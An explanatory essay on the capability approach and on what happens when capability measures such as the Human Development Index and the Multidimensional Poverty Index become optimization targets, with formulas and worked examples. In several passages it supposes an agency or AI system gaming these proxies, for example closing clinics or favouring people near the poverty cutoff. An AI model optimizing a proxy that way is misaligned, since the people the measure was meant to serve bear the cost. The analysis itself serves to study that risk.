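# Measuring people's capabilities well enough to use them as an optimization target

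## What a capability set is and what an optimizer needs from a measure of it

The capability approach is a framework in economics and political philosophy for judging how well people fare by what they are really able to do and be. Under this approach, income matters as a means to those abilities, and satisfaction is at most partial evidence of them. The economist Amartya Sen introduced the approach in a 1979 lecture, "Equality of What?", as an alternative to utilitarianism, which compares people by their happiness or satisfied desires, and to John Rawls's theory of justice, which compares them by "primary goods" such as liberties, income and opportunities. Sen argued that a person can be content with very little after years of having no choice, and that two people with equal incomes can lead very unequal lives if one of them is ill. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum later developed her own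 version, and the United Nations now draws on the approach for several of its statistics on development and poverty.

Those statistics are mostly used for description. A government might instead pay its officials according to a capability measure, or a company might train an AI system to raise one. The measure would then be an optimization target, a quantity that a person, an institution or an AI system tries to maximize. Researchers have already proposed objectives of this kind for AI agents, based on the goals people can attain. Whether a capability measure could be optimized without harming the people concerned depends on how closely the measure tracks capability, so we first need Sen's definition of the term.

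### From goods to lives

A functioning, in Sen's terms, is something a person actually does or is, such as being well nourished or taking part in public life. A capability set is all the combinations of functionings a person could achieve, including those they don't choose. *Freedom of Choice* (Sen, 1987) uses the standard illustration of two people who are going hungry, one because they have no food and the other because they are fasting, though they could eat at any time. If the two are equally undernourished, a nurse who weighs and measures them will record the same functioning for both, but only the fasting person's capability set includes being well nourished.

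Sen gave the idea a compact notation in *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985). The version below leaves out the subscript for the individual.

- *x* is the list of goods a person has, and *X* is the collection of all such lists that the person could have.
- *c*(*x*) is the list of characteristics of those goods, the useful properties they have in anyone's hands.
- *f* is a personal conversion function: one way in which this particular person can turn characteristics into functionings. *F* is the collection of all the ways open to the person.
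- *b* = *f*(*c*(*x*)) is the resulting list of functionings, one possible life.
- *Q* = { *f*(*c*(*x*)) : *f* in *F*, *x* in *X* } is the capability set, everything the person can reach by any available use of any available goods.

Saith (2001), in *Capabilities*, illustrates the chain with a sack of rice and a bicycle. Here *x* is (rice, bicycle) and *c*(*x*) is (nutrition, transport). If the owner rides the bicycle, she burns some of the energy from the rice, and *b* is (moderately nourished, transported). If she leaves it at home, *b* is (well nourished, stationary). If she has no other goods and no other ways of using these, the two lists make up her capability set. A person with an intestinal parasite ends up poorly nourished on the same rice because *F* is different, even though the goods and their characteristics are the same.

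A conversion factor is anything that affects how much functioning a person gets from a given resource. *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (Ratti and Graves, 2025) follows the usual division into personal factors such as metabolism or reading skill, social factors such as norms about what girls may do, and environmental factors such as climate. A bicycle adds a good deal to what a person can do in the Netherlands, which has cycle paths, but very little in a desert. So giving people the same additional goods can expand their capability sets by quite unequal amounts, and anyone who measures only goods will miss this.

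To get a single number for well-being from a list of functionings, one needs a "valuation function", *v*(*b*), that assigns relative values to the components, Sen wrote in a passage reproduced in *Sen on well-being* (2011). The definitions don't supply this function, so someone has to choose, for example, how much nourishment is worth how much mobility.

### One point out of the set

Surveys and official records cover what happened. At best they capture *b*, a single member of *Q*, and provide no direct information about the rest. Two people with the same capability set may choose different lives, and two with different sets may end up living the same way, as the hungry pair do. A larger sample does not help, because even a million accurate records of body weight would not show which of the underweight people had access to food.

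Saith discusses two ways around the difficulty. Researchers can ask people what they could have done, but answers about imagined situations are probably less reliable than reports of actual choices. Researchers can also estimate the set from observed behavior, but this requires a model, chosen in advance, of how likely a person with a given capability is to use it. For example, the chance that someone with real political freedom will make speeches or write to newspapers also depends on her education and the institutions around her, so a model fitted in one country may be inaccurate in another.

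Sen also proposed including choice in the description of the functioning itself. A "refined" functioning, written *x*/*S*, is doing *x* when one could have done anything else in the set *S*. Fasting is then a different functioning from starving, and a person's achievements carry some information about her options. Saith reports that Schokkaert and Van Ootegem used a questionnaire to collect data on 46 refined functionings in Belgium in 1990. Measuring refined functionings still requires finding out what was in *S*.

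An outcome can indicate whether people have an option when almost everyone who has the option takes it. Almost everyone who can live longer does, so Sen was willing to read life expectancy as an indicator of the freedom to avoid an early death. The figures he used for 1984 also show that income can be a poor indicator of that freedom. South Africa had a national product of 2,340 dollars per head and a life expectancy of 54 years, while Sri Lanka had 360 dollars and 70 years. Outcomes are harder to interpret for functionings such as going to university or joining a political party. Many people who could do these things don't, so a low rate of take-up might mean exclusion or indifference.

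### Three ways to value a set

Even if the whole set were known, which is a generous assumption, it would still need a value before anyone could say whether it is better than another set.

The most convenient way to value a capability set is by the option the person chose. This needs only data that surveys already collect, and Saith notes that most empirical work settles for it. But it can score a well-fed, well-clothed prisoner as highly as a free person living in the same material conditions. It can also understate people's opportunities when they choose out of duty. If a graduate takes a badly paid post in her home village because her parents need her, the life she picked may be much worse than the best one she could have had.

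Valuing a set by its best option removes this second problem. Economists normally do this in consumer theory, where they judge a budget by the best bundle it will buy and call the method indirect utility. The method requires someone to identify the best option, which is not always possible. For example, it may be unclear whether (well nourished, stationary) is better or worse than (moderately nourished, transported). The method also counts no loss when a set shrinks to its single best option. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, imagines a graduate called Jill whose favourite occupation is civil engineering. By the best-option method, a society that lets Jill be an engineer and nothing else does as well by her as one that offers engineering among a wide range of careers.

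Sen even doubted that a person's best option always stays the best when the others are removed. He suggested that a reader who picks *The Times* from a full newsstand might refuse to read it if the government banned every other paper. Standard theories of rational choice rule this out, because they require that a person who picks an option from a large set also pick it from any smaller set that contains it. If Sen is right, removing unused options may make the option people do use less valuable to them.

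The remaining method is to count the options. The count reflects Jill's loss when other careers disappear, and it requires no theory of what is good for her. A theorem also supports this method, although it looks crude.

### How three mild conditions lead to counting

Pattanaik and Xu (1990) asked how to rank sets of options by the freedom of choice they offer, and proposed three axioms. The axioms below are stated in words and follow Foster's restatement.

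- No choice: any two sets with just one option each offer equal freedom.
- Some choice: a set of two options offers strictly more freedom than either option alone.
- Independence: adding the same new option to two sets, or taking a shared option away from both, leaves their ranking unchanged.

The ranking must also be transitive, so that if *A* offers at least as much freedom as *B*, and *B* at least as much as *C*, then *A* offers at least as much as *C*. Any set must also offer at least as much freedom as itself. The theorem is that exactly one ranking satisfies all these conditions, and it ranks *A* as offering at least as much freedom as *B* if and only if *A* has at least as many options.

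Comparing {a, b} with {c, d} shows how the proof works, where ~ means "offers equal freedom". By the no-choice axiom, {a} ~ {c}, and by independence, adding b to both sides gives {a, b} ~ {b, c}. Similarly, {b} ~ {d}, and adding c to both sides gives {b, c} ~ {c, d}. Together these give {a, b} ~ {c, d}, so all pairs offer equal freedom, whatever they contain.

The argument for three options starts from {b, c} > {b}, which holds by the some-choice axiom. By independence, adding a to both sides preserves the ranking, so {a, b, c} > {a, b}. Since all pairs are equal, {a, b, c} also offers more freedom than any other pair, such as {d, e}. The same steps, repeated one option at a time, extend the result to sets of any size.

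Foster weakened the axioms to find out which one leads to counting. If adding a second option is only required not to reduce freedom, one more ranking becomes possible, the trivial one in which all sets are equal. If independence is also limited to adding options, not removing them, the possible rankings are those that count options up to some cap and ignore any beyond it. Some form of counting remains after both changes because of the no-choice axiom, which treats being made to take a wonderful job as equal in freedom to being made to take a dreadful one. Foster interprets the theorem as a result about ignorance, since someone who knows only that the options are distinct can do little except count them. That interpretation seems right, and it makes counting a weak candidate whenever we know more about the options.

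### Bad options and trivial ones

Sen objected that counting options ignores how good they are. In an example that Foster adapts from him, one set contains a great, a terrific and a wonderful option, and another contains a bad, an awful and a dismal one. Counting ranks the two sets equally, and would rank the bad set higher if it gained a fourth bad option. Trivial differences also raise the count, since a red bus and an otherwise identical blue bus are two options.

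Some economists have responded by taking quality into account. An obvious way is to average the size of the set and a score for its best option (the number of conceivable options which that option beats or equals). Foster shows that adding the same option to two sets can reverse their ranking under such an average. Suppose set *A* has three options and a best-option score of 7, while set *B* has four options and a score of 5. *A* leads by 5 to 4.5. If we add an option with a score of 8 to both, *A* rises to 6 and *B* to 6.5. The average also contains an exchange rate that nobody argued for, in which one more option, however bad, makes up for a one-point drop in the best option's score.

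Sen's 1991 proposal avoids exchange rates. It ranks set *A* above set *B* only if the best option in *A* is at least as good as the best in *B*, the second best at least as good as the second best, and so on, with *A* strictly better at some point. Adding bad options, however many, therefore cannot make up for losing a good one. But Sen's rule cannot rank some pairs, such as a set with one excellent option and a set with two decent ones. Foster finds that with five options in a strict order of merit, the rule gives no ranking in about 15 per cent of comparisons between sets. It also still counts adding a dismal option to a good set as a small gain.

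Other writers look at how different the options are. Saith cites Brandolini and D'Alessio, who would count the distance between options, since an economist at a central bank has a wider choice if the alternative is to be an artist than if it is to be an academic economist. Counting distance deals with the red and blue buses, but it requires a scale of distance, and deciding which differences between lives are large is a value judgement of the same sort as *v*(*b*).

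Perhaps the best reply derives the value of variety from uncertainty about what a person will want. In the version that Foster calls effective freedom, *A* ranks at least as high as *B* only if, under every preference Jill might turn out to have, the best option in *A* is at least as good as the best in *B*. Adding an option that she would rank last under all of these preferences gains nothing. Adding teaching to engineering gains something if she might come to prefer teaching. Foster's other example is a film-goer who on some nights wants dancing and no fights, and on others fights and no dancing. She is better off choosing between the two most extreme films than between two middling ones, even though her ranking of any two films reverses with her mood.

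The ranking of capability sets depends heavily on the list of possible preferences. *Notes on Effective Freedom* (Foster 2010) explains that with a single preference on the list, the approach reduces to valuing a set by its best option. With every logically possible preference on it, a set clearly beats another only if it contains the other, and the natural way to complete that ranking is to count options. The choice between quality and number therefore depends on how well anyone can predict what people will come to value. This suggests that an optimizer should be cautious about short lists, because an AI system confident that it knew what Jill wanted would have no reason to keep her other careers open.

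### From description to target

All of these measures could be useful for description. In most towns, the number of different job advertisements probably rises and falls with the real choice of work, because the advertisements come from separate employers with separate needs. But if an official is paid by the number of advertisements, the easiest way to raise it is to split each vacancy into ten. The number was a proxy, a measurable quantity standing in for the one that matters, and it tracked the real choice of work only while nobody had a reason to inflate it. This is Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once policymakers use them for control. The common paraphrase is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

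This can happen without anyone cheating. Suppose that a score *M* is the true value *V* of a programme plus an unrelated error *E*, and that *V* and *E* are normally distributed with the same spread. Programmes that score 20 points above average are then, on average, only 10 points better than average, and the rest is luck. This matters little to a researcher comparing regional averages, because errors largely cancel over many programmes. But an optimizer selects the highest scorers, which tend to have favourable errors, and the more candidates it searches, the larger those errors tend to be. If very large errors are much more common than very large true gains, the top scorers may be hardly better than average.

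The three ways of valuing a set fail differently under this kind of pressure. If the measure counts options, an optimizer can raise the score by adding options of little value. If it values only the best option, the optimizer can delete all the others, and has reason to whenever keeping them open takes any resources. If it values the option chosen, the optimizer can score well in several ways that leave the person less free. Foster lists three ways in which Jill's choice could be corrupted: society removes occupations before she sees them, a local chieftain presses his preferences on her, or an official decides on her behalf. Each could leave her in the job she would have picked freely, so a measure of outcomes would not change.

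Social media feeds show what happens when a system optimizes a measure based on people's choices. Platforms commonly rank posts by how likely a user is to click, like or share them, and so treat what people do as evidence of what is good for them to see. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), Smitha Milli, Micah Carroll and colleagues compared the posts that Twitter's ranking selected for users with the posts they would have seen in chronological order, and asked the users about both. The ranking favoured emotionally charged posts hostile to the other political side, and users said these posts made them feel worse about that side. They also did not prefer the political posts that the ranking had picked for them. When the researchers ranked posts by users' stated preferences instead, angry and partisan material fell, but there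 were signs that users might see more of their own side's views. Clicks are a fair record of what held someone's attention, but they became a poor guide to what was good for users once a system searched all the available posts for whatever would produce more clicks.

The same may be true of any capability measure, and how badly it fails will depend on how it is constructed and who is optimizing it. Five questions help assess this, whether the measure is a national index, a questionnaire or an objective for an AI agent.

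1. Does it cover the options people have, or only the outcomes they reached? If only outcomes, fasting and starving look alike, and an optimizer can raise the score by taking choices away.
2. What trade-offs does it contain? Any formula that yields a single number fixes how much of one component makes up for a loss in another, whether or not anyone meant it to. An optimizer will use the cheapest exchange on offer.
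3. Who can game it, by raising the measure without raising what it is meant to measure? The candidates include the officials who report the data, the people who answer the questions, and the optimizer itself.
4. What does it omit? An optimizer can sacrifice anything missing from the list of capabilities at no cost to its score.
5. Does it register the risk of loss? Two families may have identical capability sets today, one with savings and the other a single bad harvest from hunger, and none of the rankings above would tell them apart.

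## The Human Development Index and its implicit trade-offs

The Human Development Index (HDI), which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) launched in 1990, is the best-known attempt to turn Sen's ideas into a national statistic. It combines life expectancy, schooling and income into one score between 0 and 1. Mahbub ul Haq, the Pakistani economist behind it, wanted governments to stop judging development by national income alone. He thought that only another single number could draw the attention of politicians and the press away from it. Sen at first considered one number too crude, but he recalled in the *Human Development Report* of 1999 that Haq won him over by admitting this and arguing that nothing subtler would displace national income. Sen then helped to design the index.

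HDI rankings differ from income rankings, as Haq hoped. UNDP's *HDR25 Statistical Annex HDI Table* (2025) lists 2023 income per person as 75,827 dollars in Brunei and 23,417 in Costa Rica, yet their HDI scores are 0.837 and 0.833. Costa Ricans live five and a half years longer, and their children can expect more schooling. Brunei ranks 51 places lower on the HDI than on income.

### How UNDP calculates the score

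The index uses four indicators, each with a minimum that counts as zero and a maximum that counts as one. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) give these limits:

- *L*, life expectancy at birth: 20 to 85 years.
- *S*, expected years of schooling for a child now starting school: 0 to 18 years.
- *M*, mean years of schooling among adults aged 25 and over: 0 to 15 years.
- *Y*, gross national income per head, in 2021 dollars with an adjustment for price differences between countries: 100 to 75,000 dollars.

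UNDP starts the life expectancy scale at 20 years because no country in the 20th century had a life expectancy below that. It caps expected schooling at 18 years, roughly the time needed for a master's degree, and mean schooling at 15 years, the highest national mean it projected for 2025. The income minimum is very low because official statistics in the poorest economies miss a lot of subsistence farming and other nonmarket production.

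The first step turns the indicators into three indices:

- Health = (*L* − 20) / 65
- Education = (*S*/18 + *M*/15) / 2
- Income = ln(*Y*/100) / ln(750)

The logarithm, ln, reflects UNDP's assumption that each extra dollar does less to expand capabilities than the one before. The second step takes the geometric mean:

HDI = (Health × Education × Income)^(1/3)

In Benin in 2023, life expectancy was 60.8 years, expected schooling was 10.4 years, mean schooling was 3.2 years and income per person was 3,806 dollars. These figures give health, education and income indices of 0.628, 0.396 and 0.550, and an HDI of 0.515.

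Norway's latest results fit the same limits for health and education. The journalist Gunnar Zachrisen (2026) reports a life expectancy of 83.6 years, 13.2 years of schooling and a score of 0.973 in *Global utvikling i krabbegir*. If Norway's income and expected schooling are both above their maximums, the formula gives 0.9725. These results cannot confirm the income minimum of 100 dollars, because a country above the maximum gets the full income score whatever the minimum is.

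UNDP describes each of the three indices as a proxy for capabilities. The indices measure outcomes, and schooling outcomes are weaker evidence of people's options than life expectancy is.

### The index in December 2026

The newest scores, published on 1 December 2026 in UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026*, show that the global HDI rose by 0.001 in 2025, compared with about 0.005 a year before 2020. Outside the pandemic years, that is the slowest progress since the index began. At this pace, the world will reach the "very high" category, which starts at 0.800, around 2060, not around 2030 as previously projected.

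Every developing region is still below its pre-2020 path, according to UNDP's *Global Human Development Progress Derailed, UN Development Programme warns*, and the projected shortfall in the least developed countries is nearly 2.5 times that in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. UNDP's head, Alexander De Croo, also pointed to cuts of nearly a third in development aid over two years (Reuters, *UN Report Shows Historic Low in Progress on Human Development*, 2026). Iceland ranks first on the index, ahead of Norway and Switzerland, and South Sudan ranks last of 193 countries, with a score of 0.410 according to Zachrisen. Sub-Saharan Africa scores 0.578 as a region and South Asia 0.685.

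UNDP has added companion indices on people's relationship with nature and on exposure to natural hazards, and its *HDRO co-authors cutting-edge research using AI and satellite imagery to estimate HDI* (2026) describes estimates of the HDI for small areas. But governments pay close attention to the national score. India reached 0.700, the threshold for "high" human development, and IANS's *India's entry into high human development category follows 35 years* (2026) reports that its government published a factsheet about the milestone the next day. Shen (2026) writes in *China enters very high human development group* that China, which scored 0.813, is the first country to have risen from the "low" group to the "very high" one.

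With Benin's 2023 figures, raising the HDI by 0.001 takes either about twelve more weeks of life expectancy or about 2 per cent more income. The formula treats these two changes as equally good, and a similar calculation works for any country.

### What makes up for a year of life

Suppose life expectancy falls slightly. How much must income rise to keep the HDI where it was? The cube root doesn't matter here, because the HDI stays the same as long as the product of the three indices does. If education is constant, small changes in the other two cancel when their proportional changes add up to zero:

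Δ*L* / (*L* − 20) + Δ*Y* / (*Y* ln(*Y*/100)) = 0

The income that makes up for each lost year of life expectancy is therefore

*Y* ln(*Y*/100) / (*L* − 20).

Neither maximum appears in this expression. Below the ceilings, the exchange rate depends only on the country's own figures and the two minimums.

In a poor country with an income of 1,000 dollars and a life expectancy of 60, the result is 1,000 × 2.303 / 40, or about 58 dollars a year for each person. In a rich country with 60,000 dollars and a life expectancy of 82, it is 60,000 × 6.397 / 62, or about 6,190 dollars. These rates apply to small changes, and making up for the loss of a whole year takes slightly more, about 61 dollars in the poor country and 6,630 dollars in the rich one.

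The same method works for schooling. A year of mean schooling is worth *Y* ln(*Y*/100) / (*M* + 5*S*/6), and a year of expected schooling is worth *Y* ln(*Y*/100) / (*S* + 6*M*/5). The table below assumes 9 years of expected schooling and 3 years of mean schooling in the poor country, and 16 years expected and 13 years mean in the rich one. All amounts are dollars of annual income per head.

| | One year of life expectancy | One year of mean schooling | One year of expected schooling |
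|---|---|---|---|
| Poor country | 58 | 219 | 183 |
| Benin, 2023 | 339 | 1,167 | 973 |
| Rich country | 6,190 | 14,580 | 12,150 |

Most of the gap between 58 and 6,190 dollars comes from the logarithm. If UNDP took a plain average of the three indices, a year of life would be worth about 10.2 per cent of income in every country, which is 102 dollars in the poor one and 6,110 in the rich one. The geometric mean barely changes the rich country's figure but cuts the poor country's almost in half, to 5.8 per cent of income. This is because the geometric mean rises more when a low index improves than when a high one improves by the same amount, and the poor country's income index is far below its health index.

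Income cancels out when one compares schooling with life expectancy directly. In the poor country, an extra year of mean schooling offsets a loss of about three and a half years of life expectancy. None of UNDP's reasons for the limits supports that ratio.

### Spending a fixed budget on the score

A hypothetical agency in the poor country has 30 dollars a head to spend each year and is told only to raise the HDI. It has three options, with invented costs. Clinics would add one year to life expectancy. A road would add 70 dollars to annual income per head. The third option is school places. Children of any one age make up perhaps 3 per cent of the population, so at 200 dollars a pupil, keeping every child in school for one more year costs 6 dollars per head of population, and the budget covers five extra years.

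The country starts with an HDI of 0.422. The clinics would raise it by 0.0035, the road by 0.0041 and the school places by 0.050. The agency would choose the school places first, even if each place cost ten times as much, and the road second.

The country may well need more schooling, but neither schooling indicator measures whether pupils learn anything, and UNDP dropped adult literacy from the index in its 2010 revision. An agency that cared only about the score would buy the cheapest school places, even if classes were huge or teachers absent. It could also neglect adults, because 1.2 years of expected schooling always adds as much to the education score as one year of mean schooling. UNDP defends this by arguing that many developing countries have adults with little schooling but are eager to enrol all their children. That is a fair reason not to mark such a country down, but the agency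 could still leave the adults as they are without hurting its score.

The ceilings change the agency's incentives. Türkiye's expected schooling in 2023 was 19.8 years, but the formula reproduces its published score of 0.853 only if schooling is capped at 18 years. The country could therefore lose 1.8 years of expected schooling without its HDI changing.

UNDP deliberately caps income, so that income above 75,000 dollars a head does not directly improve a country's score or rank. Nine countries were above the cap in 2023. The cap is useful in an optimization target because countries above it can raise their scores only through health and education, but its effect is abrupt. At a life expectancy of 82, an agency maximizing the index would give up about 7,500 dollars a head for one more year of life expectancy if income were just below the cap, whereas it would give up all income above the cap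 for one more minute. Brunei could have lost 827 dollars a head in 2023 without lowering its score.

If an international agency's target were the average HDI of the poor and the rich country, an extra year of life expectancy would add 0.0050 to the rich country's score and only 0.0035 to the poor country's. At equal cost, the agency would lengthen lives in the rich country first. Lengthening lives usually costs less in poor countries, which might reverse the choice. UNDP calculates its own global figure by applying the formula to worldwide averages of the indicators instead. A year of life then counts equally everywhere, but an extra billion dollars also counts the same in South Sudan as in Switzerland.

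National averages similarly hide inequality, so UNDP also publishes an inequality-adjusted HDI, which draws on a proposal by Foster and two colleagues. It multiplies each component index by the geometric mean of the indicator across people divided by its ordinary mean, a ratio that falls as inequality rises. The adjustment lowers Nepal's 2023 score from 0.622 to 0.437. An agency targeting the adjusted index would gain more by reaching the people who have least. But the data on health, schooling and income come from different sources, so the index cannot show whether the same people do badly on all three.

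### The dispute over the 2010 revision

Until 2010, UNDP took the arithmetic mean of the three indices, so a high score on one could fully make up for a low score on another. It switched to the geometric mean that year to limit this. Martin Ravallion, then head of research at the World Bank, responded the same year in *Troubling Tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*. He calculated that, under the new formula, a year of life expectancy was worth about half a dollar of annual income per head in Zimbabwe and almost 9,000 dollars in the richest countries.

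Under the 2010 formula, an extra year of life expectancy in Zimbabwe was worth about half a dollar of income per person, or about 0.3 per cent of the country's recorded 176 dollars. Income growth of 1 per cent would therefore have made up for losing about three years of life expectancy. Ravallion warned that a poor country's health system could collapse while modest growth kept its HDI rising. He also found that the index valued extra schooling at many times its economic return.

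Zimbabwe's figure was so low largely because the minimum on UNDP's 2010 income scale, 163 dollars, was barely below Zimbabwe's own income. A tiny gain in income was therefore a large proportional gain in the income index. UNDP later lowered the minimum to 100 dollars. On the same data, that change alone raises the implied value of a year of life in Zimbabwe to about 3.70 dollars, seven times as much. A plain average would make it about 18 dollars.

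Jeni Klugman, Francisco Rodríguez and Hyung-Jin Choi, who had worked on the revision at UNDP, defended it in *The HDI 2010: New Controversies, Old Critiques* (2011). They argued that the HDI measures capabilities and does not put a price on lives. The index includes income to represent capabilities other than health and education, and a dollar adds far more to those capabilities in a poor country than in a rich one. On this view, 58 dollars seems a low value for a life only if one ignores how much that sum can do for a person living on 1,000 dollars.

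Ravallion replied in *The Human Development Index: A Response to Klugman, Rodriguez and Choi* (2011), arguing mainly that the index involves trade-offs whatever one calls the thing it measures, and that its users should be able to see and judge them. He had already suggested another way of combining the components that would avoid most of the troubling values while still limiting how far one component could substitute for another.

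However, Eduardo Zambrano, in *The "Troubling Tradeoffs" Paradox and a Resolution* (2017), found that versions of the index with more sensible trade-offs can rank countries less sensibly. In an invented example, one country has an income of $75,000, a life expectancy of 39.5 and an education index of 0.3. Another has an income of about $2,740, a life expectancy of 52.5 and an education index of 0.5. A plain average values a year of life in poor countries more highly than the geometric mean does, but it puts the first country ahead by 0.533 to 0.500. The geometric mean puts the second ahead by 0.500 to 0.448, which most people would probably find more reasonable.

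### Reading the index and maximizing it

The UNDP economists' defence works reasonably well for people who only read the index. They can look up a country's life expectancy as well as its HDI, and no clinic closes because of the formula's implicit trade-offs. For the broad comparisons Haq had in mind, having a sensible ranking matters more than getting every trade-off right.

The defence fails when the HDI is used as an optimization target. Suppose the poor country already has clinics that add a year to its life expectancy, and spending the same money on roads would raise annual income by 70 dollars per person. An agency told to maximize the HDI would close the clinics, because 61 dollars is enough to make up for the lost year. The agency would be treating the 61 dollars as a price, even if UNDP regards it as a comparison of capabilities.

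Closing the clinics might be right if 70 dollars expands people's capabilities by more than a year of life does. That is possible for people living on 1,000 dollars a year, but the formula contains no evidence about those people. The 61 dollars follows from the two minimums and the way UNDP combines the indices. Moving a minimum for statistical reasons can change the answer sevenfold, as Zimbabwe's case showed.

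Zambrano's finding makes the problem harder because a formula may rank countries believably, which is the usual test, and still have exchange rates that nobody would accept as instructions. An optimizer works with small changes from where a country is now, so those rates affect its choices more than the ranking does. A rule that no component may fall would at least keep the existing clinics open. But the agency would still build the next road before the next clinic and have no reason to check whether the children in its new school places were learning to read.

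## The Alkire–Foster method and the global Multidimensional Poverty Index

Unlike the HDI, the global Multidimensional Poverty Index (MPI) uses data on individual households, so it can show when the same people face several problems at once. UNDP has published it since 2010 with the Oxford Poverty and Human Development Initiative (OPHI), a research centre led by the economist Sabina Alkire. The index counts the ways in which each household is deprived, using a method that Alkire and Foster set out in general form in *Counting and Multidimensional Poverty Measurement* (2009).

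### Four people and ten indicators

Users of the method choose the indicators, cutoffs and weights. The table below applies those of the global index to four invented people, each from a different household. They come from UNDP's *2026 Global Multidimensional Poverty Index* (2026), with the definitions shortened. Everyone in a household shares its deprivations. The weights are in eighteenths, and each person's column shows the weight of every indicator in which that person is deprived.

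| Indicator | A household is deprived if | Weight | Rosa | Samuel | Tara | Victor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nutrition | any member with data is undernourished | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Child mortality | a child has died in the past five years | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Years of schooling | no member has completed six years | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| School attendance | a child is out of school before finishing class eight | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
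| Cooking fuel | it cooks with dung, wood, charcoal or coal | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sanitation | its toilet is unimproved or shared | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Drinking water | it has no improved source within a 30-minute round trip | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Electricity | it has none | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Housing | the floor, walls or roof are of inadequate materials | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Assets | it has no car or truck and at most one smaller item, such as a phone, radio or bicycle | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
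| **Deprivation score** | | **18** | **6** | **15** | **5** | **3** |

The calculation then runs as follows.

1. Apply a deprivation cutoff within each indicator. Rosa's household cooks with wood, so it is deprived in cooking fuel, however much or little wood it burns.
2. Weight the indicators. Health, education and standard of living get a third each, divided equally among the indicators within them.
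3. Add up each person's weights to get a deprivation score. Rosa's is 6/18.
4. Apply a poverty cutoff across the indicators. The global index sets it at one third, or 6/18, so Rosa and Samuel are poor. Tara and Victor are not, and their deprivations count as zero from here on.
5. Find *H*, the share of people who are poor: 2/4 = 0.5.
6. Find *A*, the average intensity, which is the mean score of the poor: (6/18 + 15/18) / 2 = 0.583.
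7. Multiply the two to get the adjusted headcount, *M*0 = *H* × *A* = 0.292.

*M*0 also equals the sum of poor people's deprivation scores divided by the whole population. It would be 1 if everyone were deprived in every indicator.

Alkire and Foster chose an intermediate poverty cutoff because both extremes give odd results. Counting everyone with at least one deprivation would classify most people as poor when the list of indicators is long, while counting only those deprived in every indicator would leave out someone who is healthy but deprived in everything else.

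The cutoff also helps distinguish fasting from starving. The index records outcomes, so it counts a person who fasts by choice as undernourished, but that deprivation alone gives a score of 3/18, which is below the cutoff. Few people choose several of these deprivations at once. However, a household that goes hungry because it lacks food, and has no other deprivation on the list, isn't counted as poor either.

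### What the method does well

Many of the things a capability measure should cover can only be ranked. A private toilet is better than a shared one, but not by any particular number of units. *M*0 depends only on which side of a cutoff each household is on, so renumbering the categories in the same order cannot change it. Alkire and Foster point out that with most other multidimensional measures, such renumbering could reverse which of two populations is judged poorer.

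*M*0 also rises when a poor person becomes deprived in a new way. If a child in Samuel's household died, *H* would stay at 0.5, but *M*0 would rise.

Statisticians can break the index down in two ways. A country's *M*0 is the average of the scores of its regions, ethnic groups or age groups, weighted by population. It is also the sum of the indicators' contributions, where each indicator contributes its weight times the share of people who are both poor and deprived in it. In the example, nutrition contributes 3/18 × 2/4, or 29 per cent of *M*0, and cooking fuel contributes 10 per cent.

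Alkire and Foster applied their method to a 2004 survey of 45,884 American adults. They used income, self-reported health, health insurance and schooling, and counted people as poor if they were deprived in at least two of the four. Hispanic adults made up 37 per cent of those below the income poverty line but 47 per cent of the multidimensionally poor. Their share was higher on the multidimensional measure because lack of schooling and lack of insurance accounted for almost two thirds of the deprivations of poor Hispanic adults, and low income for about a fifth.

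Alkire and Foster also adapted the axioms of Pattanaik and Xu's counting theorem to deprivations, and so interpret *M*0 as a measure of "unfreedom". Counting a few serious deprivations seems easier to defend than counting options, since nobody can inflate the total with trivial variants such as red and blue buses. But like the theorem, it ignores what is being counted, except to the extent that the weights correct for this.

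### The 2026 results

In October 2026, UNDP and OPHI reported that 1.2 billion (18.9 per cent) of the 6.3 billion people in the 108 countries covered were poor. Just over half of them are children, and 616 million live in sub-Saharan Africa. Fewer people in these countries, 971 million, live on less than 3 dollars a day, according to *Beyond a single metric* (Alkire, Nogales and Ouagague, 2026).

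The number of poor people rose for the first time since the index began, by 51.5 million on a like-for-like basis. UNDP's *Global Multidimensional Poverty Rises for First Time Since 2010* (2026) attributes 15.8 million of the increase, or about 31 per cent, to newer population estimates for the 95 countries that had no new survey. The other 35.7 million reflects changes in poverty rates, further population change and differences in which indicators the surveys covered, so population growth probably accounts for more than 31 per cent of the total increase. In Angola and Zambia, for example, the number of poor people rose even though the poverty rate fell, while in Nigeria both rose.

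Annabaa's *الفقر متعدد الأبعاد.. 1.2 مليار إنسان يواجهون الحرمان من أساسيات الحياة* notes that the underlying surveys date from between 2014 and 2025. This makes the index awkward to use as a target, because a government in one of the 95 countries could have connected every village to clean water since its last survey without changing its 2026 poverty rate.

### Giving away a stove

Suppose the data were up to date, and an agency tasked with reducing *M*0 had one clean stove, with fuel, to give away. If Samuel, who lacks nearly everything on the list, gets the stove, his score falls from 15/18 to 14/18 and *M*0 falls by 0.014. If Rosa gets it, her score falls from 6/18 to 5/18, which is below the poverty cutoff. Her whole score then drops out of the calculation, and *M*0 falls by 0.083, six times as much. Giving the stove to Tara would not change *M*0, because she is already not counted as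 poor.

Rosa is also undernourished. Ending that would lower her deprivation score to 3/18, and *M*0 would fall by 0.083, the same as with the stove, so the agency would give her whichever cost less. It might instead give her a radio, because her household owns only a phone from the assets list, and a second item would end that deprivation and, by the index, her poverty.

Lifting Samuel out of poverty too would cut *M*0 by 0.208, but the agency would have to remove at least ten eighteenths of deprivation to do it. The reduction in *M*0 per eighteenth removed is four times as large for Rosa.

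Many people are in or near Rosa's position. Annabaa reports that 534 million of the world's poor, 44.6 per cent, have scores of one half or more. The other 660 million or so score between one third and one half, which means 6/18, 7/18 or 8/18 in a survey with all ten indicators. All of them would leave poverty if they lost one deprivation in health or education, or at most three in living standards. An agency that wanted quick results would start with this group and might not get to the 534 million for years.

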